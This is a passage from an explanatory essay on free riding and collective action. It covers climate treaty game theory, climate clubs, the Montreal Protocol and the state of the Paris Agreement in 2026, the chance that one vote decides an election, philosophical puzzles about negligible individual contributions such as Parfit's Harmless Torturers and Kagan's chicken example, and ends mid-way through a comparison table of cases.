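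The standard theory of repeated games implies that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation in groups of any size by threatening to stop cooperating if anyone defects. In a larger treaty, with a hundred members, a threat to stop cutting emissions if anyone left would keep everyone in, if they believed it. But after one country had left, each of the other 99 would get 287 by continuing to cut and nothing by stopping, so they would have a strong reason to forgive the departure. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, objects that governments can renegotiate, so a threat is credible only if the countries that must carry it out would not all prefer to overlook the offence. Under that condition, repeating this game does not allow more than four countries to cooperate fully.

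### Why larger gains can mean smaller treaties

A treaty's stable number of members is the cost of a cut divided by the cut's benefit to one country, rounded up. If the benefit rises or the cost falls, fewer countries are needed to make cutting worthwhile, so the treaty shrinks.

| Cost of a cut | Benefit of each cut to each country | Members of the stable treaty | Total gain under the treaty | Total gain if all 100 cut |
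|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.15 | 67 | 335 | 500 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 17 | 850 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 3 | 4 | 1,160 | 29,000 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 590 | 29,500 |
| 2 | 3 | No treaty needed | 29,800 | 29,800 |

In this model, participation falls from two-thirds of the countries to four when each country's gain from universal action rises from 5 to 290. Barrett concluded in 1998 that nearly all the world's countries can fully cooperate only when they have little to gain from it. Halving the cost of cutting emissions from 10 to 5 reduces the total gain by almost half, because two of the four members leave. If the cost falls below 3, however, every country will cut emissions in its own interest, and the free-rider problem disappears. Cheaper solar panels could therefore make a treaty harder to sustain at first and then unnecessary.

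Real countries differ from one another, and they choose how much to cut emissions as well as whether to cut them. In *Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements*, Karp and Sakamoto (2018) warn against assuming that cooperation always falls as the potential gains from it rise. In one of their examples, the amount of damage from pollution does not affect how many countries sign.

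### When larger treaties hold together

Karp and Simon trace much of the pessimism about climate treaties to an assumption about costs. If the cost of each further unit of emissions cuts rises at a steady or accelerating rate, and countries would cut a little even without a treaty, a stable treaty never has more than three members. But costs often rise in steps, because a country has to move from one technology to another.

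Suppose that each of the hundred countries can still make one cut for 10, and four more of the same size for 100 each by replacing its coal plants. The signatories will make the expensive cuts only if at least 34 countries have signed, because each cut then brings them a combined 102. With 34 signatories making five cuts each, every country receives 510. Each signatory pays 410 for its cuts, leaving a gain of 100. If one leaves, the other 33 will go back to one cut each, and the country that left will get 99. The 34th country is therefore better off joining and staying.

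The treaty of four is still stable in this example, so the outcome depends partly on what governments expect of one another. Karp and Sakamoto study negotiators who can abandon any agreement and start again. They will break up a small, ineffective treaty if they think a better one may follow, and keep a large one if they think new talks would probably fail. A lasting agreement therefore requires governments to believe that success is possible but difficult, which is the "sober optimism" of the paper's title.

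Large treaties are also possible if a technology becomes more attractive as more countries adopt it, or if breaking a treaty leads to a damaging delay before the next one. Modest treaties may achieve more than ambitious ones because they require less of each member and so attract more members. Karp and Simon report that laboratory experiments moderately support the prediction that few players join a treaty in the simplest game.

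### Climate clubs

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed changing countries' incentives. Members of his club would all maintain a minimum carbon price, through a tax or a market in emission permits, and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Non-members would still benefit from the better climate, but only members could trade with other members free of the tariff.

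In the treaty example, joining costs a country 7 on balance. Suppose each member's tariff costs each outsider 0.1. When the club has four members, the tariffs cost an outsider only 0.4, so it stays out. When the club has 71, they cost it 7.1, so it joins, as does every other outsider. Tariffs therefore create a threshold, and outsiders join only once the club has more than 70 members.

Nordhaus simulated 15 regions of the world, with carbon prices from 12.50 to 100 dollars a ton and tariffs on non-members from zero to 10 per cent. Without a tariff, no club lasted unless it required only very small emission cuts. At the lower carbon prices, a tariff of a few per cent was enough to bring in most or all of the regions. At 100 dollars, even a 10 per cent tariff could not bring in every region, because for some, paying the tariff was cheaper than cutting emissions.

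The results depend on governments accepting the tariffs. Nordhaus proposed changing international trade law to permit them and forbid retaliation, which would itself require a difficult agreement. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, agrees that a climate treaty has to enforce participation, but doubts that severe trade restrictions would be credible or seem legitimate. He recommends splitting the problem into separate but linked agreements, some on individual gases. Karp and Sakamoto add that Nordhaus's case for sanctions rests on one of the simplest models of treaties, whose pessimistic results may not hold more generally.

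### The ozone treaty

Trade restrictions have already helped make one environmental treaty almost universal. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and the world has phased out the most harmful of these chemicals.

Ozone depletion was a much easier problem than climate change because some countries had good reason to act alone. A thinner ozone layer lets through more ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits, mostly from deaths avoided. If the United States had cut its CFCs alone, it would still have gained $1,373 billion for the same cost. Costs were low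 because chemical companies could make substitutes. Because a cut was worth more to a rich country than it cost, this was what Olson called a privileged group, and the enormous gains from cooperation did not cause the difficulty that Barrett's theory predicts.

Poorer countries had less to gain from the Montreal Protocol and more urgent uses for their money, so the treaty combined payments with threats. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, explains that a fund covered developing countries' costs, which also made it fairer to threaten them. Members banned trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty. When Russia threatened not to comply in the 1990s, the other parties implicitly threatened to restrict its trade, and that worked.

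These threats to ban trade with outsiders were credible because of leakage, which occurs when production moves from countries that restrict a pollutant to countries that do not. A trade ban usually hurts the country that imposes it, but this one also kept CFC factories from moving abroad. Although leakage gives a country less reason to cut pollution alone, it gives treaty members a reason to punish outsiders.

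Barrett doubted that the same method would work for the climate. Almost everything people make causes some greenhouse gas emissions, so restrictions would have to cover a huge range of goods. He thought it was "virtually impossible" to work out the emissions behind every traded product.

Since January 2026 the EU's carbon border charge has applied to imports of cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. The charge depends on the emissions from making the goods, less any carbon price the producer has already paid abroad. Under rules adopted in 2025, importers are due to start buying certificates for their 2026 imports in February 2027. The charge is much narrower than Nordhaus's tariff. A country that exports none of these goods to the EU can ignore it, and a steel exporter might send the EU its cleanest steel and sell the rest elsewhere. But the charge gives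 governments a reason to introduce their own carbon price, because they can then keep money that would otherwise go to the EU.

### The Paris Agreement in late 2026

The Paris Agreement of 2015 attracted nearly every country by having each choose its own target and setting no penalty for missing it. Fifteen years earlier, Barrett had described how free riding can survive in a treaty that everybody signs and obeys, because each party promises too little. Negotiators can't ask for more because they have no credible way to punish countries that would then leave. He also argued that a broad, shallow treaty may be better than a deep one with few members, particularly for the climate, where a given cut costs less in total when more countries share in it.

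The latest pledges would reduce global emissions by 6 per cent by 2035, about a tenth of what is needed, according to a UN report described in Muser Press' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026). The UN Environment Programme puts the figure higher, at up to a third of the necessary cuts, presumably because it counts different pledges or uses a less demanding goal. It expects current plans to lead to 2.6°C of warming.

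The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026. In the same month, Evans reported that the country also planned to leave the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 treaty under which the agreement was made. AP's *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026) describes a UN report that raises the projected warming for this century, largely because of the American retreat.

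Other large emitters have not followed. Only the United States and Iran lack a net-zero target, according to Dunne's *Factcheck* (2026). A country reaches net zero when it removes as much greenhouse gas from the air as it emits. American emissions rose by 2.2 per cent in 2025, while China's rose by 0.1 per cent and India's and the EU's each fell by 0.2 per cent (Argus Media, *Global GHG emissions reached fresh high in 2025*, 2026). Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects a fall of 0.4 per cent in the world's fossil carbon dioxide emissions this year. It attributes the fall to the spread of solar and wind power and to the conflict in Iran, which disrupted oil supplies, and neither depends much on the treaty.

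### Does free riding explain climate inaction?

The political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger think this literature concentrates on the wrong problem. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), they reviewed the evidence that governments hold back because others might free ride, and found it weak. Governments have adopted climate policies regardless of what other countries did, and with or without a treaty to deter free riders. Finland, Norway, Sweden and Denmark all introduced carbon taxes between 1990 and 1992, years before any treaty set binding limits. Aklin and Mildenberger argue that conflict within countries explains climate policy at least as well. Coal miners, oil companies and drivers stand to lose, while other industries and voters stand to gain, and policy depends on which side wins.

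American policy fits this account well. The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026, each time because of a change of president. Its incentive to free ride hardly changed over those six years. Many governments also subsidise fossil fuels at their taxpayers' expense, and they would have reason to stop even if no other country acted on climate change.

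Amanda Kennard and Keith Schnakenberg replied in 2023 that the theory of free riding does not require governments to respond to one another. In the treaty example, a country outside the treaty loses 7 by cutting emissions however many others do, so it will ignore their policies, as Aklin and Mildenberger observed. Conditional policies would be evidence of reciprocity, which is one remedy for free riding, so their absence could mean that nobody has found a way to apply that remedy.

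This reply protects the theory of free riding but makes it harder to test, because both accounts predict too little action. Free riding predicts it because most of the benefit goes abroad, and domestic conflict predicts it because the losers are better organised than the winners. The theory of free riding also has to explain why many countries do more than nothing. Some of the reasons are private benefits, such as cleaner air and less dependence on imported fuel, and others may be moral.

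Politicians talk as if other countries' efforts mattered. Dunne quotes the British Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, saying that other countries are "not following us" towards net zero. But someone who opposes a climate policy because of its effect on fuel bills could make this argument without being moved by it. The EU's border charge is better evidence, since the EU went to considerable trouble to design it. But the charge mainly responds to the fear that factories will move abroad, which a government might have even if it cared nothing about the climate benefits other countries enjoy.

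Free riding is therefore a better explanation of why the world does too little than of why one country does more than another or changes course after an election. Free riding and domestic politics can both be part of the explanation. If most of the benefit of a carbon tax goes to foreigners, the tax will have fewer supporters at home, and its opponents will find it easier to defeat.

#### What people say they would contribute

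Surveys suggest that the public is more willing to contribute than the simple theory assumes. Peter Andre and colleagues (2024) asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1 per cent of their household income every month to fight global warming. Sixty-nine per cent said yes, but on average people thought that only 43 per cent of others in their country would. If many respondents are conditional cooperators, like most of the students in Zurich, this pessimism could reduce what they give. But the respondents did not have to pay anything, and few people have ever faced a bill of this kind.

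Evidence is mixed on whether people want their country's policy to depend on what other countries do. Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve (2013) asked people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States to choose between hypothetical climate agreements. Support rose when more countries took part and fell when the agreement cost households more. Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz (2014) surveyed people in the United States and 25 other countries and found little enthusiasm for cutting emissions only if others did the same. They found more support for economic sanctions against polluters, an approach closer to Nordhaus's club.

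Voters do not seem to find the one-per-cent argument very persuasive. In a British poll that Vowell reports, 60 per cent said that countries with less than 1 per cent of emissions should keep trying to reduce them. The figure rose to 66 per cent when the pollsters added that such countries together emit as much as China. The pollsters' claim is an exaggeration by EDGAR's figures, since it takes all the countries below 2 per cent to come close to China's total.

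### Later generations

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argues that climate change involves a problem worse than free riding. In an ordinary free-rider problem, everyone would be better off if everyone contributed, and people can reward or punish one another to get them to contribute. Neither is true between generations. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so much of the harm from today's emissions will fall on people who are not yet born. The first generation to cut its emissions pays for the cuts and gets little in return, even if all later generations do their part. Later generations cannot reward or punish it for what it chooses.

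In the treaty example, each cut brings every country a benefit of 3, but some of that benefit goes to its future citizens. Suppose only 3 per cent of it goes to people now alive, and governments care about nobody else. Each cut is then worth 0.09 to each country. If all hundred countries cut, each would receive 9 and pay 10. A world government that served only the living would therefore choose not to cut at all, even though no country could free ride on another.

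The figure of 3 per cent is deliberately extreme, because generations overlap, people already suffer from climate change, and most parents care what happens to their children and grandchildren. But each generation inherits the same temptation, along with a warmer planet, and can pass the harm on in the same way. A treaty that stopped countries from free riding on one another would not remove this temptation, because the future generations who would be harmed cannot take part in the negotiations.

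## One vote and one purchase: whether a negligible act makes a difference

A country that produces 1 per cent of the world's emissions controls hundreds of millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, but a single voter or shopper may change nothing at all. Each payment in Hume's meadow improved the land by 300 in total, although each household's share of 0.30 was too small to notice. Most votes lack even that small effect, because the same candidate would have won without them. Even a voter who cares about everyone equally may therefore wonder what good one more vote would do.

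### The chance of deciding an election

In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs treated voting as a price that citizens pay for a chance to affect the result. Self-interested citizens will vote only if

chance of deciding the election × their own gain from the better result > cost of voting

In a large electorate, the chance that one vote will decide the election is so small that an hour's trip to the polling station is usually not worth making. Almost everyone should therefore stay at home, but then a single vote would decide the election and be well worth casting. This reasoning also fails to explain why millions of people vote, a puzzle that political scientists call the paradox of voting.

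Suppose a million other people vote in a contest between two candidates, A and B. One more vote decides the result only if the others split exactly 500,000 to 500,000. The chance of an exact tie depends heavily on what the voter assumes about the other voters.

| Assumption about the other million voters | Chance of an exact tie |
|---|---|
| Each is equally likely to vote for A or B | 0.0008, or about 1 in 1,250 |
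| Each votes for A with probability 0.51 | About 10⁻⁹⁰ |
| Each votes for A with the same probability, which could equally well be anything from 0.45 to 0.55 | About 1 in 100,000 |

With n other voters, the chance in the first row is roughly √(2/(πn)). The second row multiplies that by (4 × 0.51 × 0.49)⁵⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, which is about 10⁻⁸⁷. A's expected lead there is 20,000 votes, and chance typically shifts the lead by only about 1,000, so a tie would take a shift about 20 times the typical size. In the third row, A's total is about equally likely to be any whole number from 450,000 to 550,000, and only one of those roughly 100,000 totals is a tie.

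The figure of 10⁻⁹⁰ is correct only for a voter who knows that A's support is exactly 51 per cent, and nobody knows that. Polls are often wrong by a couple of percentage points, which in this election means tens of thousands of votes, so the third row is much closer to a voter's real position before a close election.

Under the third assumption, if the electorate grows a hundredfold, a tie becomes a hundred times less likely, but the result affects a hundred times as many people. Suppose that A's victory would be worth 100 to each citizen and that every citizen votes.

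| Voters | Chance of a tie | Benefit of A's victory to everyone | Expected benefit of one vote to everyone | Expected benefit to the voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 100 million | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 10 billion | 1,000 | 0.00001 |

The expected public benefit of a vote doesn't depend on the size of the electorate. (If a coin toss would otherwise settle a tie, the benefits of a vote are half as large in both rows.) A selfish citizen still has no reason to vote, but someone who gives even a little weight to other people's interests may have a good one.

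The philosopher Toby Ord's *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024) gives a more general argument, which assumes only that the distribution of possible vote shares has a single peak. Suppose the underdog has a 10 per cent chance of beating the favourite among a million voters. The underdog could win with any of about 500,000 vote totals, so the average chance of each is 1 in 5 million. If the peak is on the favourite's side, a tie is closer to the peak than any of those totals is, so it is at least as likely as any of them and has a chance of at least 1 in 5 million. The chance of a tie can be negligible only if the underdog's chance of winning is negligible too.

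American presidential elections are more complicated, because a vote matters only if it decides a state and that state decides the election. In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) estimated these two chances using forecasts from a week before the 2008 election, then multiplied them. A vote had about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the presidency in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, and 1 in 60 million for the average American voter. The country had about 300 million people, so if the better president was worth 100 dollars to each of them, the average vote was worth 500 dollars to the country and a vote in those four states was worth 3,000 dollars. Gelman has suggested that voting for president may not be worth the time in safe states such as Utah and Massachusetts, though a close local race can still make voting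 worthwhile.

All of this assumes that the voter can tell which candidate is better. The philosopher Jason Brennan, in *On the probability of being decisive* (2012), points out that a higher chance of deciding an election also makes a bad vote more harmful. Brennan believes that people have no duty to vote, but that those who do vote have a strict duty to vote well. He concludes that if Gelman's estimates are right, most Americans ought to abstain. Even people with a higher opinion of voters can accept that these estimates give them as much reason to study the candidates as to vote.

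### Bandits, torturers and the missing threshold

An election has a sharp threshold, but many harms seem to build up without one. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined a hundred armed bandits who raid a village at lunchtime. Each eats one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. The next week the bandits have moral doubts about this, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, yet every bandit still eats a hundred beans and every villager still goes hungry. Glover concluded that a harm too small to notice still counts as a fraction of a harm.

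Derek Parfit developed the point in a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) on "mistakes in moral mathematics". One mistake is to ignore small chances, as when a voter treats a 1 in 10 million chance as zero. Another is to ignore effects that nobody can perceive. A third is to credit each person with an equal share of what a group achieves. *Do I Make a Difference* (Kagan, 2011) illustrates the third mistake with five people who save 25 lives when four of them could have done it. An equal share is five lives each, but the fifth person would have done more good by leaving to save one person elsewhere.

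Parfit's hardest example was the Harmless Torturers. In Kagan's version, a thousand people each control one switch on a machine attached to a victim. The victim feels nothing when all the switches are off and terrible pain when they are all on, but each switch adds so little current that the victim can't tell whether one more is on. The bandits leave each villager with less food, but a torturer can say that the victim's pain is exactly what it would have been, because it is hard to see how a pain could get worse without feeling worse.

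Parfit replied that an act that harms nobody may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. Nefsky argues in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* that this does not explain why an act that makes no difference belongs to the harmful set. Parfit later admitted that his own rules for membership excluded the acts they were meant to include.

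Kagan argues that such a case is impossible. With no switches on, the victim will answer "no" to the question "Are you in pain?" If no single switch changes how the victim feels, the answer must still be "no" with one on, with two on, and so on up to a thousand. But with a thousand on, the answer is "yes", so at least one switch must change how the victim feels. No torturer knows which switch that is, so each risks increasing the victim's pain. If n acts together do harm B, the expected harm to weigh against each act's benefits averages B/n.

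In a reply published the same year, Julia Nefsky objected that this argument has the form of the paradox of the heap. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding one more grain never seems to create a heap, yet a million grains are a heap. Few people conclude that some particular grain made the difference. The victim's answer could also change without any change in the pain, since people frame a vague question slightly differently each time they ask it of themselves.

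Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, argues that Nefsky exposed serious gaps in Kagan's argument but did not refute its conclusion. On three leading theories of vagueness, every case of this kind contains a threshold. This may help Kagan less than it seems, because on one of those theories, supervaluationism, it is true that some switch is the first to cause pain, but not true of any particular switch that it is the first. A torturer can therefore hardly estimate the chance of controlling that switch. *Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy*, a recent article in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, goes further, arguing that in some cases there may be no fact about whether one more contribution plays any causal role.

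Kagan is probably close to right about actual pain, though for a more ordinary reason. Nerve signals fluctuate, so a slightly stronger current should make a painful moment slightly more likely. Each switch would therefore do some expected harm, even if nobody can find a sharp line between comfort and pain.

### Buying a chicken

Kagan's main practical example is a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Suppose a customer accepts that a chicken's life on a factory farm contains more suffering than the pleasure of eating it is worth. The butcher pays no attention to a single sale, but orders another crate whenever 25 chickens have gone. A customer who has no idea how many have been sold has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering the order. The expected effect is

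1/25 × 25 = 1 chicken

Strictly, a customer's place in the queue doesn't matter. If 67 people buy chickens that day, the butcher orders two crates, and would have ordered two if any one of them had stayed away, even the fiftieth, because someone else would then have been fiftieth. A purchase makes a difference only when the day's total is an exact multiple of 25, and then every purchase does, because the butcher would have ordered one crate fewer if any one customer had stayed away. A customer who can't predict the total still has a 1 in 25 chance of changing the order by one crate, so the expected effect remains one chicken.

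The expected effect of buying a chicken changes if the customer knows how many other people will buy one. Kagan imagines a reliable caller who reports that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens today. The customer can then buy the 67th without causing another order. Kagan accepts this result but thinks such calls are rare.

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, replies that shoppers already know something similar. In one example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. He would print more the next month only if he sold over 18,000. One more customer has almost no chance of being number 18,001, so the purchase has almost no expected effect on how many shirts he prints. Budolfson argues that spare stock at every stage between farm and shop buffers production against individual purchases in much the same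 way.

Suppose the butcher has a buffer of this kind, keeping plenty of chickens in stock and ordering 25 extra only when sales reach a certain number. Other customers buy an average of 55 chickens a day. Their daily purchases follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, so the number is within 5 of the average on about two days in three.

| Daily sales that trigger 25 extra chickens | Chance that one purchase triggers the order | Expected number of extra chickens |
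|---|---|---|
| 56 | 1 in 13 | 2.0 |
| 61 | 1 in 21 | 1.2 |
| 66 | 1 in 93 | 0.27 |
| 71 | 1 in 1,130 | 0.02 |

When the trigger is far above normal sales, buying a chicken has almost no expected effect. Budolfson is therefore right that the chance of making a difference need not be one divided by the size of the batch. But when the trigger is close to normal sales, one purchase has twice its average effect. If triggers come every 25 sales and the customer has no idea where the nearest one is, the expected effect of one purchase again averages out to one chicken.

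This is the same disagreement as in elections. A customer who knows that the trigger is far from normal sales resembles a voter who knows that A has exactly 51 per cent support. Budolfson thinks the comparison favours him, because people can find reliable buffers by studying a supply chain, while the margin in an election is hard to predict. Yet most shoppers have never studied their butcher's ordering, and a butcher who throws away twenty chickens every night has a reason to order fewer. These buffers shift with average sales, so they delay the effect of a lasting change in demand more than they prevent it. Budolfson also applies his argument to electricity, but it fits poorly there because a power grid stores little energy and its operators have to keep matching what they generate to what people use.

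The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell makes a different reply in *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020). He asks how many people it would take to get past a buffer that cancels out one person's effort. If too few people would ever join, the whole group achieves nothing and has no more reason to give up chicken than each member does. If enough people might join, sales could be close to a trigger, and one more person's choice has a real chance of mattering. In both cases, if the group has a good reason to give up chicken, so does each member.

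#### What agricultural economists estimate

Economists approach the matter through prices. When one person stops buying chicken, the price falls very slightly and other people buy a little more. If a 1 per cent rise in price increases supply by S per cent and reduces demand by D per cent, production eventually falls by

S / (S + D)

for each unit that the person gives up. With S at 3 and D at 1, for example, giving up 100 chickens would reduce production by 75, and other people would eat the remaining 25. F. Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk, in *Compassion, by the Pound* (2011), estimated that production falls by 0.76 pounds for each pound of chicken that a person gives up, 0.74 for pork, 0.68 for beef and 0.56 for milk. For each egg, it falls by 0.91.

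These figures are average effects across whole markets. They can't prove that a single purchase has the same expected effect, and Budolfson disputes that inference. He adds that American ranchers decide how many cattle to raise mainly by their land, grazing permits and budgets, and would ignore a price change of one cent. But if ranchers ignored large price changes too, S would be close to zero and even a mass boycott would hardly reduce their herds. If they respond only to large changes, there must be points at which a slightly larger change in price changes how many cattle they raise. For a shopper who knows nothing about the shop's orders, three-quarters of a chicken is therefore a much better estimate of a purchase's expected effect than zero is.

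### One person's emissions

In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong asked whether it is wrong to take a fuel-hungry car for a Sunday drive just for fun. He looked for a moral principle that would condemn the drive because of climate change and found none that worked, mainly because the same harm would happen without the drive. He thought people should press their governments to act instead.

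John Broome takes the opposite view. In *Climate Matters* (2012), he estimated that the lifetime emissions of one person in a rich country destroy more than six months of healthy human life. Broome and others argue that even a single drive carries some expected harm, because it might push the climate past a threshold that makes a flood or drought worse.

Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, examines Budolfson's objection to this argument, which is that if a drive takes the world across a threshold, everyone else's emissions would have done so a moment later. A 50-kilometre drive in a large car emits about 12 kilograms of carbon dioxide, and the world emits roughly 1,200 tonnes a second from fossil fuels, so the drive brings the crossing forward by about ten microseconds.

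Broome replies that the weather is chaotic, so even a tiny change in timing could alter where a storm strikes or how severe it is. Nefsky answers that such a change is as likely to prevent a disaster as to cause one, so the two possibilities cancel out. She thinks a better reply is that global emissions might peak exactly at a threshold. In that case, if any one earlier drive had not happened, the world would never have reached the threshold. But the chance of this is extremely small.

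The short delay may also matter more than the objection allows. If crossing a threshold harms all eight billion people, crossing it ten microseconds earlier adds about 22 hours of harm in total. But nobody could feel an extra ten microseconds, so whether those hours count is the same question raised by the case of the Harmless Torturers.

Even a drive that does its full average share of damage may be hard to condemn on its expected effects, because the pleasure it gives may outweigh the harm. At 100 dollars of damage a tonne, the 12 kilograms do 1.20 dollars' worth of harm, and many people would get more enjoyment than that from an afternoon's drive. Nefsky turns this into a dilemma with two imaginary drivers. Ms Lavish heats an indoor pool, flies away for weekends and drives her SUV along a scenic road on most Sundays. Ms Green lives in a tiny flat and occasionally drives an old car to the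 woods. Suppose that one of Ms Green's trips emits as much as one of Ms Lavish's and gives as much pleasure. Anyone who judges the trips by their expected effects must then either condemn both or approve of both.

Nefsky wants to condemn Ms Lavish's way of life without forbidding Ms Green's outing. She argues for an "imperfect" obligation, which people can meet by doing enough over time instead of making the best choice on every occasion. Defenders of the expected-effect view could reply that Ms Lavish does far more harm in total. This explains why her life is worse for the climate, but not why Ms Green may take her trip if each such trip does more harm than good.

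### Reasons that do not depend on making a difference

*Inefficacy, pre-emption and structural injustice* describes another way an act can make no difference, even when the act is large and easy to measure. If one engineer refuses to design a harmful product, for example, the company may hire another. Arguments about hidden thresholds don't help in such cases, so several philosophers have looked for reasons to contribute that hold even when contributing would not change the outcome.

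#### Unfairness

A passenger who dodges the fare on a half-empty train leaves nobody noticeably worse off. Cullity, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, grants that the act may carry a tiny expected harm, as most innocent acts do. He argues that dodging the fare is wrong because it is unfair. The passenger claims a privilege that works only because other passengers don't claim it.

Glover had rejected this kind of argument. If six people can push a car up a hill and two of the eight present sit down, the others have to push harder. But, he wrote, "no-one has to vote harder because I do not vote." Nefsky thinks this misses the point, since the unfairness lies in leaving a shared duty to others, whether or not it makes their work harder. Her own objection is that fairness can require a contribution only if it does something useful. If one of the eight had the muscles of a two-year-old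 and could not move the car any faster or make the work easier for anybody, his pushing would be wasted effort and could hardly be his fair share. The person who stays at home denies that his vote would do anything useful either.

The argument also needs limits, because people receive many public goods whether or not they want them. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined neighbours who set up a loudspeaker system to entertain the street and then demand that everyone take a turn running it. Refusing seems fair, but refusing to help build a fence that protects a village from tigers seems less so. Nozick's critics point out that the fence is worth more to each villager than it costs, that its costs and benefits are fairly divided, and that it can't protect only those who agree to pay. A dispute over dues to a union that a worker never wanted is partly about which of these cases it resembles.

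#### Helping without being decisive

Nefsky believes that a contribution can help bring about a result even if the result would have been the same without it. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, distinguishes contributions that make progress from superfluous ones. She illustrates the problem with another of Parfit's cases. Ten thousand people can each pour a pint of water into a cart, and the water will be divided equally among ten thousand men dying of thirst in a desert. Each pint gives each man less than a drop more. On her account, adding a pint can help as long as the men might otherwise go on suffering partly because too few people added theirs. Once enough water is certain to reach them, another pint is superfluous.

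In *What is the point of helping*, James Fanciullo argues that Nefsky's account gives the wrong results in some cases, and that even if people have a reason to act when they can't make a difference, it isn't the one she identifies. A sceptic may also ask why anyone should care about helping if it leaves the men no better off. Nefsky's account is most convincing while the outcome is still open, but in those cases the expected-effect view often recommends contributing too.

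#### Belonging to a set that is enough

In *Free Riding* (2008), the historian of political thought Richard Tuck defended a similar idea. Suppose a candidate needs 500,001 votes and gets 600,000. Any 500,001 of those votes are enough to elect the candidate, so each voter can belong to a set that brought about the victory. Tuck argued that someone who wants to help bring about the result can rationally vote for that reason, even knowing that the candidate would have won anyway. He also thought that the view that a negligible contribution is pointless became common only in the twentieth century, and that Olson's argument about contributions nobody notices relied on it.

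Tuck's argument explains why supporters turn out for a candidate who is far ahead, but it depends on what they want. Voting gives something to a person who wants to be among those who elected the candidate, but nothing to a person who wants only the victory. The argument therefore gives many voters, but not all, a reason to vote.

#### Making an outcome more secure

A newer proposal looks at how easily an outcome could have been different. If a bill needs 50 votes and has 60 supporters, eleven of them would have to change their minds to defeat it. With a 61st supporter, twelve would. The extra vote doesn't change the result but makes it more secure. In *Reasons for action*, Gunnemyr and Touborg (2022) hold that reasons for acting come from differences of this kind. *Difference-Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy* uses the same idea to argue that people have some reason not to make a harm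 more secure, even where no threshold exists. This fits the torturers well, since each switch makes it harder for the others to spare the victim by stopping. But the reason must be weak when the margin is enormous, because nobody benefits from the 600,001st vote for a candidate who needs 500,001.

#### When nobody else contributes

These accounts disagree about cases where other people are certain to provide the good, but they mostly agree about cases where the good needs many contributors and has none.

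| Basis of the reason to contribute | Others are certain to provide the good | Nobody else will contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Expected effect (Kagan) | No reason | No reason |
| Unfairness (Cullity) | Reason | No reason |
| Helping (Nefsky) | No reason | No reason |
| Belonging to a sufficient set (Tuck) | Reason | No reason |
| Security (Gunnemyr and Touborg) | Some reason | Only if others might still join |

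Cullity accepts this limit on the argument from unfairness. A person who contributes nothing when no one else contributes takes no advantage of anyone, so a group could bring disaster on itself without any member treating another unfairly. He doubts that real disasters are usually free of unfairness. If the people of an island use up its resources over several generations, the last generation can complain that the earlier ones took more than their share.

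Nefsky regards the limit as a serious weakness of the unfairness argument, because the argument then gives nobody a reason to go first. But her own account provides a reason only while others might still contribute, and it is hard to see why anyone should contribute otherwise. If the water cart is certain to leave with a single pint, each man will get a ten-thousandth of a pint and go on suffering. The owner of that pint would do better to persuade other people to fill the cart, or to give the pint to one thirsty person. According to the Institute for Futures Studies, the philosopher Andrea Asker began a three-year project in 2026 to develop an account that combines several kinds of reason.

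Hume's meadow is different because its drains have no threshold. Each payment does the same good whether or not anyone else pays, so the first household has as much unselfish reason to pay as the thousandth.

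## What decides whether small defections add up to failure

If a hundred people defect, Hume's meadow loses a tenth of its benefit under one production function and all of it under another. The seven cases differ in their production functions and in four other ways that affect how much damage a defection does.

| Case | How contributions combine | Distance from the threshold | Inequality of members | Visibility of defection | Penalty |
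|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour unions | Roughly a sum | No known threshold; about nine in ten covered US workers are members | Small | Union officials know who pays | Compulsory fees in some private workplaces; none for US public employees |
| Laboratory groups | Usually a sum; a threshold in the climate-risk game | Half the groups facing a 90% risk narrowly missed theirs | None | The experimenter decides | Only where players can pay to punish |
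| NATO | A sum, plus private benefits for each ally | Unknown | Extreme: the United States outspends all the others together | High | Embarrassment and American pressure |
| Mackerel | A sum of catches, with a critical stock level | Stock of 3.2 million tonnes, critical level 3.07 million | Moderate | High for quotas, lower for catches | Almost none, except against Russia |
| Measles | A threshold near 93% immunity, with protection weakening before it | US coverage a little below the target, some communities far below | None, but refusals cluster | Schools know, other parents rarely do | Loss of a school place, unless exempt |
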